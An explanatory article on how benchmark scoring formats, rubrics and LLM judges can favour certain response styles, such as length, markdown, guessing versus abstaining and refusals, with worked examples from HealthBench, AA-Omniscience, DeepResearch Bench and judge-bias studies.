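# How benchmark scoring rubrics can favour particular models' response styles

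## How answers are scored, and what response style is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare AI models. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, benchmarks are the usual basis for saying that one model is better than another. Each model gets a score, and a table called a leaderboard ranks the models by score. If every question has one correct answer, a short program can mark the answers. Many benchmarks instead ask for essays, advice or conversation, and a human reader or a second language model has to judge how good each answer is. Those judgments can depend on how an answer is written as well as on what it contains. A model may therefore rank first partly because the length, layout or tone of its answers suits the scoring.

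### Three scoring formats

Many benchmarks still score answers against a stored key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held up to 2024. They found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some answers, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge, meaning that the model scored the answers. A key can't be used to score advice, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. For the same reason, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed older automatic measures that compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Human readers can score such answers, but they are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tested strong language models as judges instead.

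In an invented example, a user asks, "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more?" Answer A reads, "No. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." Answer B contains the same two facts under bold headings. It also opens with a line of sympathy, suggests water and rest, and ends by advising the user to see a pharmacist if the headache lasts.

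In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. With a single overall score, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark, perhaps 7 out of 10 for A and 8 for B. In criterion-by-criterion marking, the judge decides whether the answer meets each item in a rubric, a written list of things to look for. A rubric for this question might give 5 points for telling the user to wait four hours, 3 for stating the daily maximum and 2 for saying when to seek help. It might also have a negative criterion that takes off 5 points if the answer recommends another dose now. Answer A earns 8 points and answer B earns 10.

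Each format has its own weakness. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical as models are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 12 models make 66 pairs and 40 make 780. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge is replaced. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that criteria avoid both the comparison and the numerical scale. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chat assistants, uses 48,562 criteria, with weights that the judge does not see. But somebody has to choose the criteria. If the paracetamol rubric had left out the one about seeking help, A and B would have tied. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of rubrics as measuring instruments, makes the general point that a different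 rubric yields a different measurement even when the judge stays the same.

### From marks to a lead

With overall scores or criteria, a model's place on a leaderboard is usually its average over all the questions. Pairwise verdicts need another step. A common choice is the Elo system from chess, which Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, set out as follows. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

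E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K is a constant, 32 in their case. Two models that both start at 1000 have an expected score of 0.5 each, so the winner of their first comparison moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. A model 100 points ahead is expected to take about 64% of the available score. Chatbot Arena, the platform that Zheng and colleagues describe, collects votes from the public. A user puts one question to two unnamed models, votes for the better answer, and only then learns which models they were. The formula uses only the result, so a vote for accuracy and a vote for pleasant layout move the rating by the same amount.

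A lead is the difference between the top model's score or rating and the next model's. It can be small enough to be due to luck, and readers often can't tell whether it is, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Recognisable styles

Response style means a model's habits of length, formatting, tone and hedging, and how readily it refuses. Style can affect rankings only because models write differently. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers removed everything except markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold type and lists,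 accuracy was still 73.1%. In a separate test on four smaller models, telling the models to write one short paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%. ChatGPT tended to give long explanations with headings and bold type, while Claude tended to give short, plainly formatted answers.

Those models date from 2024, but their successors' texts are no harder to tell apart. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Fable 5.2 a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without training a classifier. Claude named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers the figure was 35.1%, and the strongest detectors attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which Desai and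 colleagues connect with reports that some developers train on Claude's output. A rubric could easily reward or penalise the traits that identified each developer. GPT models hedge their claims and flag gaps in the evidence, Claude models treat opposing views charitably, and Gemini models use many adjectives and stock phrases. A criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" would favour GPT models' hedging, regardless of which model knew more.

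Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the five chat models with 91.4% accuracy after another model had paraphrased their answers, and with 58.1% accuracy when it had only summaries. A model is therefore recognisable partly by what its answers mention, as well as by how they are worded. This blurs the boundary between style and content, so anyone who tries to subtract style from a score has to decide where to draw it.

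Models can differ in style without anyone rewarding the difference, so Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, looked for a link between style and preference in real user votes on pairs of models. They scored answers on traits such as friendliness and use of emphasis. From those traits alone, they could predict which model had written an answer 80% of the time and which answer the user had preferred 61% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either, so the traits carry some information about preference, though far less than about authorship. The correlation doesn't show whether users liked the traits themselves or something that went along with them.

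Wu and Aji had more control, because they decided what was wrong with each answer. They prepared 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, varying length, factual errors and quality of English. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated answers of about 100 words with around three minor factual errors at 1206, and correct answers of about 50 words at 1096. By the Elo formula, the flawed answer should win about 65% of the time. Human experts rated the two about equally, at 1024 and 1029. The instructions had asked the judge to consider the level of detail, so the result is partly due to the scoring rules as well as the judge. Stylistic fit is the part of a score that comes from a match between a model's habits and what the rubric or judge rewards.

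### Capability, style and disposition

Capability is what a model can do, such as knowing the safe interval between doses. Style in the narrow sense is how it presents what it knows. Disposition is what a model does when it is unsure or a request looks risky, especially whether it answers, guesses or declines. Disposition is part of response style in the wide sense because it is a habit, not an ability, but it deserves separate treatment because it changes which questions get an answer.

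In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate how scoring can favour a response style with two similar models, one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, the model that guesses scores higher because some of its guesses are right.

Real models can also know about the same amount but differ in how readily they answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an accurate account of 38.80% of the subjects. Llama made things up in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. If only correct answers count, the two models tie. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, scaled to run from −100 to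 100. Applied to the same figures, that rule gives Llama about +9 and Gemma about −20, a gap of nearly 29 points with no change in what either model knows. Under the same rule, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in *AA-Omniscience*.

The most knowledgeable current model is not the most cautious. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy on this test, 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model unlikely to be chosen for its knowledge, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%.

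Safety refusals raise the same problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing firm Vals AI gave it. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5 declines, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible. The second measures what a user gets from Fable 5 itself, but indicates very little about what the model knows about biology.

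### Taking a lead apart

A simple sum helps to keep the possible causes of a score separate:

observed score = capability + (style weight × model's style) + judge favour + contamination + chance.

Stylistic fit arises only from the combination of the scoring's style weight and the model's style. Judge favour is extra credit a judge gives to particular models, especially itself and related models. Contamination is what a model gains from training on the test items or on data that reflects the judge's preferences. Chance is the variation in scores that comes from which questions were selected and how the model and judge happened to respond in that run.

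Suppose model X scores 69 and model Y scores 64, and the style weight is 0.5. X has a style value of 10 and Y has 6, measured by, say, how thoroughly their answers are laid out. All the numbers are invented.

| Source of points | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| Style weight × style | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Judge favour | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Contamination | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
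| Chance | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Observed score | 69 | 64 | +5 |

X is the more capable model, but by two points rather than five. If the scoring gave layout a weight of zero, X's lead would shrink to three points. If the weight were −1, so that the rubric penalised elaborate layout, Y would win by one point.

The sum is a crude aid to thinking. Its terms are not independent, since a judge may favour related models precisely because their style is familiar, and heavy formatting may make a judge miss errors, in which case style and capability do not simply add. Nobody can recover five unknowns from one published score, so researchers have to hold the other terms constant to learn about any one of them. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of judges that rate scientific ideas, does this for the style weight. Its Style Bias Index measures how far a score moves when the presentation of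 an idea changes but the substance stays fixed. A low value does not show that a judge is useful, since a judge that gave every idea the same mark would also have no style bias. The study therefore also tests whether the judge detects real differences in quality.

### When style belongs in the score

A style weight above zero can be justified. The advice about paracetamol, however accurate, is not much help to a patient who cannot follow it, so a medical benchmark may reasonably score clear wording. Some of HealthBench's criteria concern the tone of communication. The rubric in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, follows legal grading practice and explicitly gives marks for organisation, terminology and formal correctness as well as for the correctness of the result.

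Current models also differ in clarity. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had tied to reading difficulty, such as rare word combinations and long stacks of nouns. All nine frontier and near-frontier models they tested used more rare word combinations than human writers did. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons. A benchmark that ignored such differences would miss something that matters to readers.

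Whether a style criterion is legitimate or a bias depends on the claim that the score has to support. Psychologists call this construct validity, and Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score "provides evidence for making claims about the target phenomenon". They advise measuring the phenomenon and nothing else. A criterion for plain wording therefore belongs in a rubric that measures how useful advice is to patients, but it would distort a score meant to measure medical knowledge. In either case, a judge that gives extra credit for bold headings when no criterion mentions them is biased, and so is a rubric that rewards length on the assumption that long answers are thorough.

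Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although users care about whether a system can do mathematics, not how it did on one mathematics test. A score that depends partly on style can be a fair measure of how well a model writes for patients or drafts a legal opinion. It is a mistake, though, for a leaderboard to present that score as general capability, the ability that makes a model do well across many different tests. Wu and Aji's remedy was to have judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 a better judge of factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the verdicts of crowd workers. Separate ratings also let readers see whether a model leads because its answers are right or because they are well written.

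## What the scoring rules themselves reward

A benchmark's scoring rule determines how much an answer gains or loses by adding a detail, guessing or declining the question. Readers can therefore work out some of the response styles it rewards from the rule itself, without running a model.

### Criteria that add up

OpenAI's *HealthBench* contains 5,000 conversations about health. Its 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, are the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. A judge decides on each criterion separately, and the score for a conversation is

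score = (points of all criteria met) / (total of the positive points).

Meeting a negative criterion lowers the numerator of the score, but the denominator excludes negative criteria, so a single conversation can score below zero. The overall score is the average across all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public implementation of the test, illustrates the formula with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. Slightly reworded, the sample rubric looks like this:

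| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about doses | +4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The positive points add up to 22. An answer that covers only the reason for insulin and the monitoring scores 12/22, or 0.55. Adding a sentence about how fine modern needles are raises the score to 0.82, and a reminder to check doses with her doctor raises it to 1. A paragraph on the discovery of insulin would not change the score, even if it made the useful advice harder to find. Unless extra text contradicts a point that earned credit, it can lower the score only through the two negative criteria, which cover invented content and jargon but not length.

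Adding a sentence of doubtful value then raises a response's score on average. Suppose the sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a 4-point criterion and a 5% chance of counting as a fabrication, which loses 8 points. It gains 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points on average, although four such sentences in five earn nothing. A model that habitually adds one more piece of advice will make these small gains across thousands of conversations, except where it has already met every positive criterion.

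HealthBench's mix of criteria also appears to favour detailed answers. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% quality of communication and 4% following instructions. These are shares of the number of criteria, so they only roughly indicate the shares of points. However, the benchmark includes 360 conversations that test whether a model adjusts its level of detail to the user's needs. Completeness also matters in medicine because omitting a warning sign can do harm.

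A HealthBench score is an imperfect measure of medical knowledge because a model gets no credit for facts it knows but leaves out. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, scored 0.16. Few people would conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo knew more medicine. Physicians who answer briefly would lose points under HealthBench's formula, though the two scores alone can't show that brevity was the reason. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

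Other ways of combining criteria change how much risk is worth taking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, in which a model gets the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail. The same rule could be applied to the insulin rubric, with fabrication as the guardrail. Suppose an answer has 18 of the 22 points, and one more sentence is sure to earn the last 4 but may contain a fabrication. Under HealthBench's formula, the sentence is worth adding if the risk of fabrication is below 50%, because the sentence earns 4 points and a fabrication deducts 8. Under the guardrail rule, the risk must be below 18%, because a fabrication would also forfeit the 18 points already earned.

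All-pass scoring penalises omissions far more heavily than additive scoring does, but it doesn't penalise surplus text either. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks and credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. If a model met each of 13 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it would average 90% under an additive rule and about 25% under all-pass. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 33.2%, for GPT-6 Astra. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, combines all-pass scoring with a zero for any material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that matters to the task. An incomplete answer already scores zero, so the hallucination rule deters extra claims only in answers that are otherwise complete.

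### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 8 right, and the other abstains on all 40.

| Rule | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68 | 60 |
| Correct minus wrong | 68 − 32 = 36 | 60 |
| Correct minus a quarter of wrong | 68 − 8 = 60 | 60 |

The models know the same amount, and the penalty for a wrong answer decides which of them leads. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points and an abstention earn 0. A model that has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than k. A benchmark that wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold t must therefore set

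k = t/(1 − t).

Kalai and colleagues propose this penalty. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (Their paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but under the formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Plain accuracy has no penalty (k = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The guesses in the example were right 20% of the time, so they break even at a penalty of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a point.

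Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model had no reason to abstain. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge uses a rubric to score each answer from 1 to 10. Under that rubric, an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a "fair" answer containing invented facts, so replacing an answer key with a rubric does not by itself remove the reward for bluffing.

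The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can matter as much as its existence. *AA-Omniscience*, where the penalty is one point, also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures imply that Gemini answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and Claude about 33%. Gemini therefore leads by about 14 to 10 with a penalty of one point, but a penalty of two points puts Claude ahead, with a score of about −23 to Gemini's −27. They tie at a penalty of roughly 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%.

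That calculation assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the penalty rose, but a well-calibrated model should abstain more often. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the question. *AA-Omniscience* tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Since a penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 50%, a model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will abstain more often than is best for its score.

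For much of the benchmark's history, the most accurate model did not have the highest net score. The table shows the leaders at four points. The launch figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, the next two sets from later Artificial Analysis rankings, and the figures for the current version from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Time | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
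| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

At launch, GPT-5 tied for first on accuracy, but its hallucination rate of 81% brought its net score down to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36%, led on net score because it made fewer wrong guesses. GPT-5.5 was later the most accurate model but came third on net score, with 20. The next reversal was small, since Claude Fable 5.1 was only one point behind GPT-6 Astra.

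On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures even though it still guesses. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67 after losing a point for each wrong answer, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and the other 9% are abstentions or partly correct. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It has so few questions left to get wrong that a one-point penalty can't overturn its lead in knowledge, though a larger penalty might. Scores from version 1.1 are not comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer and added new ones.

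How readily a model guesses can also change a lot between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Artificial Analysis uses another rule when it includes this test in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. In the example above, the guessing model would get 6.8 points (6.8 + 0) and the abstaining model 11 (6 + 5), a difference of 4.2 points on the whole index between two models with equal knowledge. A model that declined every question would get 5 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

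In a few subjects, the treatment of safety refusals has a much larger effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The same change lowered its score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the large effect on GPQA Diamond is hard to see in the overall score.

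### Getting the answer out of the text

Even on a multiple-choice test, the scoring program has to find the chosen letter in the model's response. It usually does this with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. If the pattern is written to match "Answer: C", the program will miss "The correct option is C", or a letter with asterisks around it to make it bold, and give a right answer zero. Suppose model X gets 80% of the questions right but the program misses one in twenty of its correct answers, while model Y gets 78% right and always uses the expected format. X then scores 76%, which is lower than Y's 78%.

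Artificial Analysis still uses regular expressions for Global-MMLU-Lite, which has about 6,000 four-option questions, and for MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 ten-option questions. For open answers it uses a language model, which handles unusual phrasing better, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such judges will occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

A change of judges gives some idea of the size of marking errors. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests, including *AA-Omniscience*, with GPT-5.6 Luna, and adopted a new version of a customer-service test that corrected marking errors. Most models moved by less than one point on the Intelligence Index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, enough to matter in a close ranking. These shifts reflect the whole update, and the old judges were language models too, so they don't give an error rate for answer extraction.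 To estimate the error rate of regular expressions, someone would have to read a sample of the answers that scored zero and count the correct ones.

Some format rules are deliberate. One question in *AA-Omniscience* asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is only partly correct and earns no points, and "28.0" is wrong and loses a point. A model that tends to round its answers scores lower under this rule, which is fair here because the question specified the precision.

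### Who wrote the criteria

Writing criteria by hand is expensive, so some benchmarks use a model to write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how good such rubrics are, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The pairs were chosen to be hard, and in many of them the answer people rejected was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long as the one they preferred. Experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves and with the experts' rubric. For four of these models, the table gives the share of pairs on which the model agreed with the human preference.

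| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven judges agreed with human preferences 22 to 28 points more often when they used the experts' rubrics than when they used their own. Extra computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 48.0% of pairs when it sampled four rubrics per task and on 46.8% when it sampled 32, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

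Most of the criteria in the model-written rubrics matched nothing on the experts' lists. Across five methods of generating the rubrics, the unmatched share ranged from 54% to 76%, and the rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. A criterion that no expert thought of may still be sensible, but some of the examples are hard to defend. One user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another, which can't be done. The model's rubric required completeness and penalised the answer that said so.

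Like a test with no penalty for guessing, both rubrics give a model that produces something a higher score than one that asks for missing information or questions an impossible request. The effect was strongest on safety questions, where judges using their own rubrics agreed with people 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using the experts' rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which surface features mislead, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. Even with the experts' rubrics, judges got around 15% of pairs wrong. In one case the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. The experiment did not test whether a rubric written by a model favours answers from that model or related models.

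That possibility matters for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 expert-written research assignments on which AI agents search the web and write long reports. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini also decided how much comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability should count on each task, and wrote the criteria for each. It then marked every report alongside a reference report, and the reference reports came from Gemini's own Deep Research agent. The final score is

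score = report's marks / (report's marks + reference's marks),

so a report as good as the reference gets 50 out of 100. Gemini Deep Research came first with 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's agent with 46.98, Perplexity's with 42.25 and Grok's with 40.24. In terms of the formula, Gemini's reports earned about 96% of the reference's marks and OpenAI's about 89%.

The judge, the criteria, the reference and the winner therefore all came from one model family. If the judge treats the reference as the standard for a good report, reports with similar scope and organisation have an advantage, and another Gemini report is most likely to be similar. Du and colleagues do have evidence against this concern. On 50 Chinese tasks, the method agreed with human experts about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. Without the reference, the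 method's agreement with the experts fell to 66.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini did nearly as well as Gemini when used as judges. The Gemini judge also scored OpenAI's agent slightly higher than Gemini's on instruction following.

Those results make crude favouritism unlikely, but a preference too slight to affect the overall agreement rate could easily produce a lead of 1.9 points. A more direct test would be to repeat the ranking with reference reports from OpenAI's agent, or from people, and see whether Gemini still came first.

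*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as comparing reports with "expert reference reports". Experts wrote the tasks, but Gemini wrote the reference reports, so readers who rely on this description may not know to test whether the scoring favours Gemini's style.

*DeepResearch Bench* also counts the cited statements in each report that their sources support. This scoring is additive, with no deductions for unsupported statements. Gemini averaged 111 supported statements per report and Perplexity 31, although Perplexity's citations were accurate more often (90% against 81%). An agent that writes long reports with many citations will do well on this count even if some of those citations are inaccurate.

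### What the arithmetic leaves open

A scoring rule shows the direction of an effect and sometimes its maximum size, but its effect on a real ranking depends on how much the models differ in the habit it rewards. If every leading model already tells the woman with diabetes about needles and doses, a reward for thoroughness will not separate them. Abstention could make a large difference at the launch of *AA-Omniscience* because one model attempted only 42% of the questions, while every other model attempted at least 65%.

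A model's score also depends on how the judge applies the rule. When Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, exactly as OpenAI had reported, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.22. On a sample of 250 especially difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.180, whereas OpenAI had reported 0.02 and 0.08 for the difficult set. Claude's new lead is within the margin of error, but the rise in both scores is far too large to be chance, and the criteria and formula had not changed. To find out how many points a response style is worth, researchers need to compare answers that have the same content but differ in form, scored by the judge the benchmark uses.

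## Experiments that change the form of an answer and keep its content

Researchers can make such a comparison by rewriting an answer in a different style and asking the judge again. For example, they could turn the two facts in the short answer about paracetamol into a bulleted list, add nothing else, and have the judge compare the new version with a rival's answer. If the judge now picks a different winner, and would not have done so if shown the original pair again, the layout changed the verdict.

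Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this procedure. Their benchmark, CALM, covers 12 biases. For most of them, a model or a fixed template alters one thing in the prompt, and the researchers count how often the judge's verdict changes.

### Keeping other causes out

Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

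excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on repetition.

If 15% of verdicts change after the edit and 4% change when the judging is repeated without the edit, the excess is 11 percentage points. A judge counts as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points.

The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. CALM's data always puts the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues avoid this by putting the better answer first in half of the items. Another solution is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels out a preference for either position.

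It also matters which answer the researchers edit. A judge's bias towards padding shows up only when the worse answer is padded, because the judge would choose the better answer anyway if that were the padded one. The reverse is true of a bias against padding. Lukassen and colleagues tested padding on both the better and the worse answer.

Keeping the content the same is harder. Some edits leave the answer untouched, such as a note claiming that 90% of people prefer it. But a model that rewrites prose may drop a fact or correct a mistake. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had people rate the quality of answers before and after such rewriting, and the ratings stayed about as high. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had human annotators decide which edits should change the correct verdict, because letting a model decide would mean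 testing a model against itself. The researchers also used three separate model families to write the edits, verify them and judge the results.

A judge can pass such tests without detecting real differences, so Chen and colleagues also made small edits that changed the content by making scientific claims go further than the evidence. The verdicts of their seven judges stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. The judges detected the overstatement 12 percentage points more often when a claim was broadened to cover more situations than when it lost a hedge or gained a word such as "substantially". Removing a hedge therefore counts as a change of content, and a model that habitually overstates its claims may lose few points for it.

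### Markdown and length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges between April and June 2025. The core of the test was 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. It also wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no facts. A third set of pairs contained two identical answers. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was always the right verdict. The bias score is

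b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

For example, a judge that picks markdown 36 times, picks prose 6 times and declares 8 ties scores (36 − 6)/50 = +0.60. A judge that always picks markdown scores +1, and one with no overall preference scores 0.

Soumik added 25 pairs, each made up of a full answer and a version of it cut to about 40% of its length. In those pairs, the longer answer really was better.

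| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose full answer over cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

No judge's preference for a position exceeded 0.04 when the two answers were identical. The judges also saw the markdown pairs in both orders, so position can't explain the scores in the first column. Soumik calls style the dominant bias, which is true of Claude and the two Gemini models, but Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its preference for markdown.

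All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but Llama and the Gemini models also rewarded extra words that added no facts. Claude's preference for shorter answers is much less certain. Its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. In 16 of the length pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so Soumik scored the pairs by their actual length.

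Other researchers have found much weaker preferences for length. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges, in which the bias towards longer answers was below 0.011 for every judge. The audit may have measured bias differently, but it is a good reason not to assume that judges in general reward length.

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored +1.00 on mathematics, but 0.00 and +0.25 respectively on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45) and, slightly, for coding (−0.15). Each figure is based on only 20 verdicts. Still, the pattern may arise because headings and lists make technical explanations easier to follow, which would justify some of the preference.

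To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of cases, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%, close to the human figure. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, so the choice seems to be nearly a matter of taste for readers.

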